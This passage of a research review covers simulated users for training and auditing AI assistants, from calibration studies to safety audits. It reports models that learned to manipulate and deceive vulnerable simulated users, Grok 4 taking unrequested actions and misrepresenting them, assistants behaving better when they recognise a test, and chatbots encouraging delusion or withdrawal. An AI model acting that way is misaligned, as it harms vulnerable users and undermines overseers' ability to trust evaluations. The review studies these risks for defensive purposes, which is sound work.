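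The study also found that assistants tended to be better when trained with simulated users who matched real users in message length, meaning and when they ended the conversation. How closely the simulated users matched people's capitalisation or word length made no clear difference.

CollabLLM's assistant impressed real people and this role-play-trained one didn't, which is harder to explain because their simulated users had nearly the same instructions. But CollabLLM started from a larger model, and its reward included task success and a penalty for length. Its participants each rated a single assistant, while participants in Suh and colleagues' study compared two replies at every turn. The new result therefore shows only that one common way of using role-played users failed to help people with writing, not that role-played users are useless. No people tried the assistants trained with real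 first messages or personas.

The last row of the table raises a more basic doubt about whether simulated users are needed, because that assistant trained without one. It read part of a real conversation, wrote the next reply, and was rewarded for that reply alone. On WildBench it did about as well as the assistant trained on the learned user, and better than all those trained on role-played users. WildBench suits this method because it also scores a single reply to a fixed conversation, so it can't give credit for a question that helps only later in the conversation. In whole conversations with simulated users, the assistant trained on the learned user scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher than this one.

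Nobody compared these two assistants by having real people use them, so it's unclear whether simulating the conversation helped people at all or the benefit came from the real conversations behind the simulator. A developer with a large collection of real chats should probably try the simpler method first.

### Simulated users that also give the marks

Most of these methods need a separate judge, which adds to the cost and may assess the conversation differently from the user. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated users that rate the assistant themselves. Before each message, the simulated user writes an evaluation that the assistant can't see. It contains a private thought and a rating from 1 to 5. It also records whether the assistant followed the instructions and whether the user's reaction is praise, criticism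 or neither, with a short reason for any praise or criticism.

In one conversation, a simulated user wants help with a browser extension and the assistant misunderstands the set-up. The hidden evaluation is a 2, with the reason "Misunderstood my setup", but the visible message is only "try something different". A judge that saw only the message might not realise how bad the reply was.

Real chat logs don't contain such evaluations, so Naous and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro infer them from the conversations. Of about 239,000 evaluations, 14% contained criticism and only 1% contained praise. They then fine-tuned Gemma models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters to write both the evaluation and the message.

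The simulator's ratings agree only moderately with people's. On 909 conversations that human users had rated, the trained 4-billion-parameter simulator's ratings had a correlation of 0.38 with the users' ratings, compared with 0.24 for a model of the same size that was only prompted. At 27 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.38 for the trained simulator and 0.34 for the prompted model, a difference that wasn't significant. Gemini guessed what the original users had thought, so the simulator may also have learned Gemini's assumptions.

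The researchers used the 4-billion-parameter simulators to train a small assistant, then tested it on WildBench. It satisfied 28.8% of the checklist items before training, 39.8% after training with a prompted simulator and a separate judge, and 41.4% after training with the new simulator's own ratings. The difference between the two training methods is small, at 1.6 percentage points. The researchers estimated its uncertainty by having each trained assistant answer the tasks three times, which doesn't show how much the results would change if they repeated the training.

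The clearer advantage of training with the simulator's own ratings is that it took about 55% less computation than training with the same simulator and a separate judge. Naous and colleagues don't report testing the assistants with real people.

This study also found less benefit than Suh and colleagues did from fine-tuning the simulated user on real messages. With a separate judge in both cases, switching from a prompted user to a fine-tuned one raised the score by only 0.8 points, compared with 5.1 points when Suh and colleagues trained an assistant of the same size. The two studies used different simulators and judges, so the size of the benefit evidently depends on the set-up.

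### How an assistant can exploit its simulated users

The table lists the main gains in automatic scores next to what people found. The rows use different scales, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable between rows.

| Training method | Automatic score | Result with people |
|---|---|---|
| Group self-play | Werewolf wins: 55% to 72% | No test reported |
| Credit for single messages, on three dimensions instead of one | Goal score: 7.21 to 7.81 | Raters' goal score: 5.80 to 5.89 |
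| Looking ahead with role-played users | Maths accuracy: 11.0% to 16.5% | Satisfaction up 17.6% |
| Eight environments, 4-billion-parameter model | Average score: 0.29 to 0.53 | No comparison with an untrained model |
| Simplest role-played user | Score with that user: 68.5 to 88.5 | Preferred to the untrained assistant 50.6% of the time |
| Learned user | Score with that user: 60.9 to 82.5 | Preferred to the untrained assistant 58.1% of the time |
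| Learned user with hidden ratings | WildBench items: 28.8% to 41.4% | No test reported |

One reason an automatic score can rise without real improvement is that simulated users approve too easily, as they did in Wang and colleagues' task-planning study. This can distort training with GRPO, which calculates a reply's advantage by subtracting the group's mean rating from its own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a simulated user rates four replies 4.9, 4.9, 4.9 and 5.0. The last one's advantage is (5.0 − 4.925) / 0.043 = 1.73. If the ratings were 1, 1, 1 and 5, the best reply would have the same advantage. A trivial preference can thus influence training as much as a large difference in quality. In practice the effect may be limited, since Naous and colleagues' assistant improved about as much with a prompted user's own ratings as with a separate judge.

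Even with a better simulated user, a biased judge can give misleading scores. In Suh and colleagues' tests with the learned user, the judges used in training gave the assistant trained on the simplest role-played user 72.9 and the untrained one 60.9, but people had no preference between the two. The assistant may have learned to produce what those judges score highly, such as thorough and neatly structured replies, which some participants found stiff. The human study covered only writing, so real improvements on other tasks could also explain part of the disagreement between judges and people. Suh and colleagues used different judges for WildBench to reduce the risk of rewarding the assistant for matching the training judges' biases, and its advantage there was modest.

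As training changes the assistant, its conversations can also become unlike those the simulated user was trained on. The simulated user may then react unrealistically and reward something that would annoy a person. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from real conversations and simulating only a few more turns, but the assistant would then learn less about questions whose benefits come much later.

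The most worrying possibility is that an assistant learns to manipulate people. UserRL's persuasion environment shows how a reward could encourage this. The simulated user starts by strongly agreeing with a controversial claim, and the reward depends on how far the assistant moves them towards strong disagreement. The simulated user is instructed to point out fallacies, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the assistant's arguments are true. An assistant could therefore score well with a false argument that the simulated user finds convincing.

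In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train models on approval from simulated users, comparable to a thumbs-up from a real one. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

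An average score would hardly reveal such targeting. If 2% of users were vulnerable and an assistant manipulated all of them but treated the rest well, it would still behave properly in 98% of conversations. A test with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of including no vulnerable users (0.98⁵⁰). Because the experiment used simulated users, it can't show how many real people would be vulnerable or how easily a model could recognise them. But it shows that a model can find and exploit a small vulnerable group without being told to.

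Later researchers have tried to make the reward harder to exploit. Naous and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Abdulhai and colleagues in which an LLM judge scores every turn to make the assistant less deceptive. Suh and colleagues cite the manipulation result as an example of the risk of training a model on an imperfect score, and recommend checking with several judges. Both measures could miss an assistant that singles out a few users, so developers would also need to test with vulnerable personas and examine the results for each kind of user separately.

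## When can a test score from simulated people be trusted?

Suppose an airline's agent succeeds with 70% of simulated customers and a rival agent with 60%. The airline could conclude that its agent will succeed with about 70% of real customers, or only that its agent is better than the rival. It could read the failed conversations to find faults. It could also compare the agent's results across different simulated customers and conclude that the agent serves everyone equally well.

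Different conclusions from a simulated test need different evidence. The success rate is right only if simulated customers cause failures about as often as real ones. A ranking of two agents can be correct despite a large error in their scores, as long as the error is similar for both. One convincing example is enough to establish that an agent has a fault. A claim about fairness requires the simulator to be about equally accurate for every group of users.

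### One agent, different customers

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-4o agent on the shop tasks from τ-bench, using different models to play the customer. The agent's success rate on all 115 tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o (67.8%) and Kimi-K2-Thinking (71.3%) fell in between. Each figure averages three runs, so the smaller differences may be chance. But two developers who used different customer models could report scores about nine points apart for the same agent.

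The researchers then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customers in 18 of the tasks. They had measured each task's difficulty by running it five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and they chose three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. The simulated success rate on the 18 tasks was therefore 50.0% by design.

With the US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time on 18 tasks. The 67.0% to 75.9% above covers all 115 tasks, so the figures aren't comparable. On the same 18 tasks, the gap is only 4.8 percentage points.

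That gap is small because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on the tasks it never solved with simulated customers, and with 39.0% of people on the tasks it solved 60% of the time with simulated customers. The calibration error, which averages such gaps across the difficulty levels, was 15.1 points.

Some of this would happen even with a perfect simulator, because five runs are too few to measure a task's difficulty well. An agent that solves a task one time in five has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing all five runs, so the hardest level probably includes some tasks that the agent failed every time by chance. Chance doesn't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%, but with three tasks per level, a single unusual task can change the result a lot.

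Simulated and human conversations also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who was responsible. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones, and the customer alone in 40.0% and 62.2%. Many of the human failures came from participants who misunderstood their instructions or followed only part of them. Real customers have no instructions to follow, so 45.2% isn't a reliable estimate for them either.

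Simulated customers are more useful for finding faults. If the agent refunds the wrong order, a developer can confirm the mistake by reading the transcript, even if the customer was simulated. But the simulation can mislead developers about which faults are common. The agent left out or misstated required information in 31.4% of simulated conversations, compared with 12.2% to 23.6% of conversations with people, depending on the group. It took unnecessary actions in only 5.6% of simulated conversations, compared with 7.6% to 13.3% of those with people. A developer who fixed faults in order of their simulated frequency might start with the wrong ones. Even if a simulated test finds no faults, people might still find some.

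### Dialect, age and country

The US participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. Participants in the other countries were all aged 18 to 34.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
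| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |

A developer who checked the simulator only with Standard American English speakers would find that its average nearly matches theirs (50.0% against 50.6%), and would miss that it is more than ten points too high for AAVE speakers. The difference between the dialect groups remained significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. This difference was largest among older people, although that comparison includes only 22 AAVE speakers. The differences between countries were not significant.

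The study can't show that dialect caused the gap, because race and dialect always went together in the sample. The two groups' messages were also very similar on the features the researchers counted. Standard American English speakers wrote 12.6 words per turn and used polite words in 19.1% of turns, compared with 12.4 words and 19.7% for AAVE speakers. A developer who compared simulated and real customers only on length and politeness would therefore miss whatever caused the agent to do worse.

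Changing the simulated customers' instructions had mixed effects. When the researchers told them to use polite words sparingly, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers but rose by 2.4 for Standard American English speakers. When the researchers gave them a typical name and a home city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai, the error fell by 7.9 points for India and rose by 8.6 for Kenya. Some of these changes may be noise, since the researchers recalculated the difficulty levels each time, and the politeness instruction alone moved 11 of the 18 tasks to another level. Still, a developer can't assume that adding a nationality to a persona will make the simulation more accurate for people from that country.

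### Why a ranking can still be right

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result. The researchers collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with one of nine assistants on a maths problem or a document such as an email or story. Participants chose their own problem or topic and rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played each user in a new conversation with the same assistant on the same task, and a separate GPT-4o judge rated the assistant.

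The main comparison was between simulated users with and without a profile. GPT-4o wrote the profiles from the real conversations. A profile could describe what the person already understood, what kind of document they wanted, how they wrote, and how they responded to suggestions. A profile of how the person interacted worked best for maths, and the full profile worked best for documents.

The researchers measured agreement with Spearman's ρ, which compares the order of two sets of scores:

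ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Here n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. ρ is 1 when the two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. If two adjacent assistants in a ranking of nine swap places, ρ is 1 − 6 · 2 / (9 · 80) = 0.98.

| What the ratings rank | Maths, no profile | Maths, profile | Documents, no profile | Documents, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
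| Single conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups (assistant and difficulty or document type) | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| The nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Dou and colleagues emphasise the middle row, where profiles clearly helped, and conclude that simulated users are a practical alternative to human evaluation at less than 3% of the cost. But a developer choosing between assistants needs the bottom row, which is less encouraging. The simulator ranked the nine assistants well for maths, and slightly better without profiles, but it ranked them poorly for documents with or without profiles.

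Much of this contrast comes from how far apart the human ratings were. In maths, the assistants' average ratings ranged from 5.6 to 8.4, so the order was fairly clear. For documents, seven of the nine assistants averaged between 8.45 and 8.82, and another group of people might have ranked those seven differently. The simulator did identify the weak assistants. Its Pearson correlation with the human averages for documents was high, at 0.93, because that measure depends on the sizes of the differences and not just on the order.

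Agreement on single conversations is also low partly because people rate differently from one another. When two people worked on the same document topic with the same assistant, their ratings differed by more than one point 42% of the time. A simulator would need to know a lot about a person to predict a single rating well.

The profiles may also have made the simulator look better than it would in a new test. They came from the conversations the simulator was meant to reproduce, and they included how users expressed frustration and whether they asked for clarification. If a bad assistant annoyed a user, the profile could include that annoyance and help produce another bad conversation. A developer testing a new assistant has no such conversations to build profiles from. For documents, giving the simulator only the range of the real user's message lengths worked as well as giving it the full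 profile (0.71 against 0.70 in the middle row).

Both studies can be right because they measured different things. Let b be a simulator's error for a particular agent, meaning its simulated score minus its score with people. For agents A and B,

simulated difference = real difference + (b_A − b_B).

Suppose agent A succeeds with 60% of people and agent B with 50%. If the simulator adds 15 points to both, it overstates their success rates but still ranks A first. If it adds 15 points to A and 27 to B, they score 75% and 77%, and B wrongly ranks first. Seshadri and colleagues tested one agent, so they measured the simulator's error for that agent but not whether the error would differ for another. Dou and colleagues compared nine assistants, and in maths the differences between them were usually large enough to outweigh the simulator's errors.

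A ranking is therefore most reliable when the agents are of a similar kind but differ widely in quality. It's less reliable when one agent has adapted to simulated users, for example because its developer trained it with them. An agent might also recognise a simulated user and behave differently, which the next section covers.

### An agent among simulated people

In a group conversation, a developer also has to test when the agent speaks and how it affects relations between the participants. *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is such a test for AI mediators, built from six negotiation exercises that Harvard Law School uses in teaching. In one, a drug company and a health insurer negotiate the price and terms of a new medicine.

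Claude Sonnet 4 plays all the negotiating parties, each with a private ranking of the options on every topic. Before each turn, the mediator under test decides whether to speak. If it stays silent, the program uses the Inner Thoughts method described earlier to pick the party with the strongest motivation to speak.

GPT-4.1 then reads the transcript and tracks each party's attitude on each topic. It scores how far every pair agrees, from 0 to 1, and the program averages the scores. The main result is

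consensus change = average agreement over the last 10 turns − average over the first 10.

The researchers compared negotiations with no mediator, a generic mediator, and a "social" mediator that looks for misunderstandings, bad feeling, faulty reasoning and breakdowns in communication. They also varied how the parties behaved. Each figure is an average over 30 simulated negotiations, in percentage points.

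| The parties' behaviour | No mediator | Generic mediator | Social mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No assigned style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The social mediator seems to help when the parties compete, but when the parties avoided difficult topics, negotiations went better without any mediator. The test is useful for finding this kind of problem because a developer can replay the same negotiation with one thing changed, which would be hard to do with real negotiators.

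The scores are weaker evidence about real negotiations. Human annotators found the simulated conversations natural (4.35 out of 5), and 91% of the time they agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two excerpts showed more consensus. These checks support the scoring, but they don't show that real negotiators would respond to the mediator as Claude did. The choice of judge may also affect the scores. In a comparison of three models as mediators in one scenario, GPT-4.1 rated its own interventions far higher than the others' (4.8 out of 5, against 3.8 and 3.9), although o4-mini's mediation produced slightly more consensus.

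Microsoft Research has suggested using ProMediate's measures as training rewards. A mediator trained that way could learn what persuades negotiators simulated by Claude and earns high scores from GPT-4.1, so its developers would need a different test to find out whether it had improved.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a less formal approach in *DialogLab*. Their toolkit lets designers try out a group conversation before real people take part. A designer sets up the participants, their roles and the turn-taking rules, and can add interruptions. The designer can then play the human participant or have a model do so.

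The simulated human has three modes. In the first, it speaks only when addressed. In the second, it joins in according to preset rules. In the third, it suggests a message that changes the subject, adds detail, asks a question or reacts emotionally, and the designer decides whether to use it. Afterwards, a dashboard shows who spoke, for how long and who interrupted whom. In the trip chat, a designer could have Petra change the subject just as the assistant asks about budgets, and see whether the assistant returns to the question.

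Fourteen people tried DialogLab and found the mode in which the designer chooses the messages the most engaging. They also rated it slightly more realistic than the other two modes, but that difference wasn't significant. One participant complained that the characters kept thanking and complimenting each other. Hu and colleagues did not formally evaluate the quality of the dialogue. DialogLab can therefore help a designer discover that an agent handles interruptions badly, but not estimate how often this would happen with real people.

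### When real groups wanted the AI to speak

In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked members of real group chats when they would have welcomed a message from an AI. Their benchmark, PITCH, is based on 35 typed conversations among 89 people, in groups of two to four. Some groups planned a trip or an event, and others discussed a research topic.

After chatting for 15 to 25 minutes, the participants reread the conversation and wrote factual messages that could have helped, such as the name of a cheaper restaurant or the price of a bus ticket. Each group member then marked the ideal moment for a message and the range of acceptable moments, or said it shouldn't appear at all. Finally, they saw one another's answers and could revise their own. This produced 1,091 judgments about 384 messages.

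The group members agreed on the ideal moment for only 30% of the messages, but for 77% there was at least one moment that everyone found acceptable. The benchmark therefore counts a model's choice as ideal if it matches any member's ideal moment, and as acceptable if it falls within any member's range of acceptable moments.

Wang and colleagues tested 15 models in 28 configurations. Some tests showed the models the full transcript. Others revealed it one turn at a time, and a model couldn't reverse a decision to send the message. People who hadn't taken part in the chats also did the turn-by-turn version.

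| Who decides, and what they see | Ideal | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Models, full transcript | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| Models, live but with the next five turns visible | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| People, live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% |

A test that shows a model the finished conversation makes the model's timing look far better than it would be in use. In live conversations, the models' main fault was speaking too early. They sent 46.4% of their messages before any member would have wanted them, compared with 39.7% for people. In the models' written reasoning, 92.8% of the justifications for speaking concerned only the message's relevance to the current turn, and just 0.14% concerned whether a later moment might be better.

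The difference between models and people is less certain. The paper reports 192 human choices in one place and 331 in another, and with either number, a gap of 4.7 points could be due to chance. The best configuration, Gemini 3.6 Flash with reasoning, chose an ideal moment 32.8% of the time, well above the human average. The task is hard for anyone who can't see what comes next, while the group members could see the whole conversation when they made their judgments.

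A simulated group couldn't have provided these judgments. A transcript records what people said, but not when they would have welcomed something nobody said. In the trip chat, a list of cheap guesthouses might embarrass Dana if it appears right after she hesitates, or help her if it appears right after Petra proposes the spa hotel, and only Dana can say which. A developer could ask the simulated Dana, but her answer would be another model's guess. If that model also treats relevance as a sufficient reason to speak, it will probably rate as welcome the same early messages the agent under test would send, and the test will miss the fault.

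One of ProMediate's measures, which rewards a mediator for stepping in quickly after agreement drops, shows how this could go wrong. Speed may be right when a negotiation is breaking down, and PITCH covers only factual messages. But no real negotiators were asked whether they wanted a faster mediator, and the social mediator had its worst results with the conflict-avoiding parties, even though it was much faster than the generic mediator there.

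PITCH is limited because its participants came largely from universities and judged messages that never appeared in their chats. A real message would have changed what people said next, so these judgments can't show whether the messages would have improved the conversations.

Studies with real groups can also be inconclusive. In *Are We Generalizing from the Exception?* (Müller, Jeschke and Richert, 2025), 188 visitors to a museum in Bonn talked to an AI guide, 113 to a robot and 75 to a virtual character. German has separate singular and plural words for "you". The guide used the plural with some groups and the singular with others, as if only one person were there.

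Using the plural had no significant effect on satisfaction with either guide, but the study could have missed a real effect. Müller and colleagues calculated that they had only a 63% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed, and would have needed about 270 people for the usual 80%. Most of the groups were also pairs, and some conversations may have contained few sentences where the wording mattered. An LLM judge might well have preferred the grammatically correct version every time, but the museum still wouldn't have known whether its visitors cared.

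### How to validate a simulated test

Before running a test, a developer should decide which conclusion the test needs to support. If the aim is only to find faults, simulated users may be enough, provided that somebody reads the transcripts to confirm that the faults are real. For any other conclusion, the developer needs to compare simulated users with people.

A sensible first step is to run the test with several simulators, ideally based on models from different companies and including one that wasn't used to train the agent. Seshadri and colleagues also recommend checking results across several user models. If the agents' ranking changes with the simulator, it isn't reliable, and the developer can stop there. If the ranking stays the same, the simulators may still share faults, such as being too polite or too forthcoming.

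The next step is to have people do some of the same tasks. The developer can then use the difference to correct the simulated score, much as Hullman, Broska and colleagues suggest for research on human behaviour:

corrected rate = S_all + (H_sub − S_sub).

S_all is the simulated success rate on all tasks, and H_sub and S_sub are the human and simulated success rates on the tasks that people also did. With the figures from *Lost in Simulation* for GPT-4o as the customer, S_all + (H_sub − S_sub) = 67.8 + (45.2 − 50.0) = 63.0%.

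That figure would be misleading because the 18 tasks include a larger share of hard ones than the full set, and the simulator's error depends on difficulty. The developer should choose the human-tested tasks at random, or calculate a correction for each difficulty level and weight it by that level's share of all tasks. The developer should also use separate runs to sort tasks by difficulty and to measure the simulated success rate. Otherwise, failures due to chance will look like errors by the simulator.

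The participants also need to resemble the agent's future users. A developer who wants to claim that an agent is fair has to recruit enough people from each group and report each group's results separately, because simulated personas may represent some groups much worse than others.

To check a ranking, the developer needs people to try several of the agents, including some with similar scores. Detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 60% takes nearly 400 conversations with each agent, assuming the usual 80% chance of detection and one conversation per person. Dou and colleagues spent about $10,000 collecting their human conversations, an amount many companies can afford. If the human results can't separate two agents, the developer should report a tie, even if the simulator gives one of them a clear lead. The developer should repeat the check after a major change to the agent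 or the simulator, because either could change the errors that the first check measured.

Group tests need more people, because members of the same group influence one another. The 89 participants in PITCH provided only 35 separate conversations. For the trip chat, a developer could use simulated friends to check whether the assistant ever asks Dana about her budget in front of everyone. To learn whether it speaks at the right moments, the developer would have to let real groups of friends plan a trip and then ask each person privately whether it did.

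## What can simulated users reveal about an assistant's safety?

Some safety tests are hard to run with real people because they could cause harm. To find out whether an assistant encourages a suicidal person to withdraw from friends, a developer would have to let a suicidal person talk to an assistant that might do so. Researchers also can't ethically give volunteers a delusion, or make them emotionally dependent on a chatbot, to see how the chatbot responds. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to simulate users.

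### Distress that builds up slowly

Many safety tests score the assistant's reply to a single alarming message, but people often reveal distress gradually. A student who wants help with coursework might mention over a long conversation that they sleep badly, eat little and miss classes.

Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, measured how much this matters. With three mental health support workers, they wrote nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. Each has five cues that are worrying only in combination. The user mentions the cues either all together in message 21 of an everyday conversation or one at a time. The support workers decided what a good reply would be, from gently suggesting support to pausing the task. The table gives the share of conversations in which the reply met their standard.

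| Assistants | Cues in one message | Cues spread out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4, Llama 4 Maverick | 26–59% | 3–6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 | 68–97% | 59–87% |

A single-message test would greatly overstate how well most of these assistants protect people. The user's messages followed a fixed script, which makes the comparison precise, but a scripted user can't turn down help or argue with a refusal.

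*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots with simulated teenagers. Twelve clinicians helped design the test and wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17. GPT-5.6 Terra played the teenagers in conversations of up to 20 exchanges. When a chatbot refused something, the program copied the conversation and continued each copy differently. In one the teenager accepted the limit, in another they rephrased the request, and in a third they applied emotional pressure. The copies were identical up to the refusal, so comparing them isolated the effect of the teenager's reaction.

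An LLM judge applied 22 safety criteria where they were relevant, and the chatbots failed 43.3% of these checks. Telling the chatbot the user's age, and instructing it to focus on safety and avoid encouraging dependence, lowered the failure rate to 24.9%. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but the chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time. Without the instruction, emotional pressure raised failure rates on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse by 10 to 12 percentage points.

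Clinicians rated the simulated teenager "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments. But they know how teenagers talk to clinicians, and teenagers may talk differently to a chatbot.

*Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses a similar approach to separate delusion from distress. Its 30 personas go through 16-turn conversations with and without a delusional framing.

### How an assistant drifts out of character

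An assistant's usual manner is also a persona, because the model could play many characters and developers train it to play a helpful one. Like role-played characters, this default persona can drift. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tracked this drift inside three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters.

As a model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. Lu and colleagues had each model answer the same questions, both as itself and in 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost. They averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the average over all roles from the average for the default assistant. They call the resulting direction in the space of activations the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it indicates how closely the model keeps to its usual character. Consultants and reviewers are near the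 assistant's end of the axis, and ghosts and bards are far from it.

The researchers then had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play users in four kinds of conversation. For each kind, they wrote five personas and generated 20 topics per persona, which gave 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The assistants stayed close to their default character when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The pattern held for all three assistants and all three user simulators, so it doesn't depend on one particular simulator.

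The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis. Practical questions kept the assistant in character, while emotional disclosures and demands that it reflect on its own nature drew it out of character. The amount of drift therefore depends heavily on what the simulated user writes. If real people in distress return to practical matters more often than simulated users do, their assistants may drift less. Lu and colleagues say that a study with people would help confirm the effect.

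Drift matters because it is associated with harmful behaviour. In a separate experiment, the further a role prompt had moved the model from the assistant's end, the more often it answered the harmful question that followed (a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52). The role also mattered, since the model gave more harmful answers when playing a demon than when playing an angel at a similar distance. In one long conversation, a simulated user grew attached to Llama 3.3 and said they wanted to leave the world behind. Llama endorsed the idea, although it had been cautious earlier in the conversation.

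To limit drift, the researchers set a minimum position on the axis, a method they call activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here h is the list of activations, v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it and τ is the minimum position. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If the position is 3, the formula adds 2v to h, which raises the position to 5. If the position is 7, h stays the same.

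When prompts told the model to play a harmful character, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%. It didn't lower scores on four tests of ability. For conversations with distressed users, Lu and colleagues instead replayed a few cases with the same user messages, and the capped Llama recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. These replays can't show how the users would have reacted to the better replies. It's also unclear how well capping works on the largest current models.

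### Auditing with a simulated user and a judge

Developers also use simulated users to search for problems they haven't thought of. In Petri, a tool Anthropic released in October 2025, an auditor model receives a short description of a scenario. It plays the user, invents the results of any tools the assistant calls, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

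Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 scenarios on each model, with two different auditors and three judges. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had asked for and misrepresenting them when questioned. Petri 3.0 lets testers adapt the auditor and the assistant's side separately. Its release coincided with Anthropic's handover of the project to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026).

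Petri explores a wide range of behaviours, whereas its companion Bloom measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages, in which a model studies a description of the behaviour, invents scenarios that might elicit it, plays the user in them, and scores the results from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. One benchmark tests whether an assistant encourages delusions, such as a user's belief that they can communicate telepathically with a pet. On 40 transcripts, the best judge's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the researchers' own, although the researchers had refined the judge's instructions partly on that model's mistakes. In the current version, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the judge also scores how realistic the scenario was and whether the assistant noticed the test.

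Weilnhammer and colleagues built their mental-health test on Petri. They combined five vulnerabilities, such as depression and psychosis, with six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or playing down symptoms. Each of the 30 resulting simulated users talked to nine chatbots three times, for up to ten turns. Concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, most steeply with users prone to mania or psychosis. Part of this increase may come from the simulated users' instructions to elicit unsafe replies.

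A second experiment gives clearer evidence that the chatbot's own replies affect the rest of the conversation. The researchers took conversations in which a chatbot had given a seriously concerning reply, replaced that reply with a safer one, and let the conversation continue. Even this single change modestly lowered the chatbot's scores over the next five turns, by about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale compared with the unaltered version.

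Clinicians found the exchanges fairly realistic, rating them 4.15 out of 5. Their ratings of concerning behaviour correlated at 0.49 with the judge's and 0.41 with each other's. The judge is therefore about as reliable as one clinician, and neither is very reliable when rating a single reply.

### When the assistant notices the test

An assistant that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. A simulated user can reveal the test by behaving implausibly. If Dana announced in her first message that she had lost her job, then pasted Petra's card number into the group chat, the assistant might well suspect a test. Testers can't always remove other clues, such as unusual access to sensitive information, because the scenario may depend on them.

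*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures of test awareness, one of which is how often the assistant mentions unprompted that it may be in a test. This gives a lower bound on awareness, because an assistant can notice a test without mentioning it. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no chatbot that recognised their audit, but they would have missed any that recognised it without saying so.

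For the other measure, the realism win rate, the researchers show the model one transcript from a test and one from real use, and ask which is more realistic. A model that can't tell them apart would pick the test 50% of the time. This measure is probably closer to an upper bound on awareness of being tested, since a model that can identify a test when asked may not have suspected one during the conversation.

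Petri's realism filter has another model check each of the auditor's messages and request a rewrite if it seems implausible. On Claude models, the filter reduced mentions of being tested by a median of 37.2%, and by 47.3% when combined with more realistic scenarios. But some models also took less unprompted initiative. Anthropic thinks the temptations had become so subtle that the models missed them. According to Meridian Labs' version history, the filter approves a message if the checking model refuses to assess it, so some of the most disturbing messages may go unchecked.

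Ahlqvist and colleagues tried a method that takes more compute. The auditor drafts four versions of each message, a copy of the assistant under test criticises their realism, and the auditor revises them. The copy then picks the most realistic version.

| Assistant | Realism win rate, ordinary audit | With revised messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
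| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

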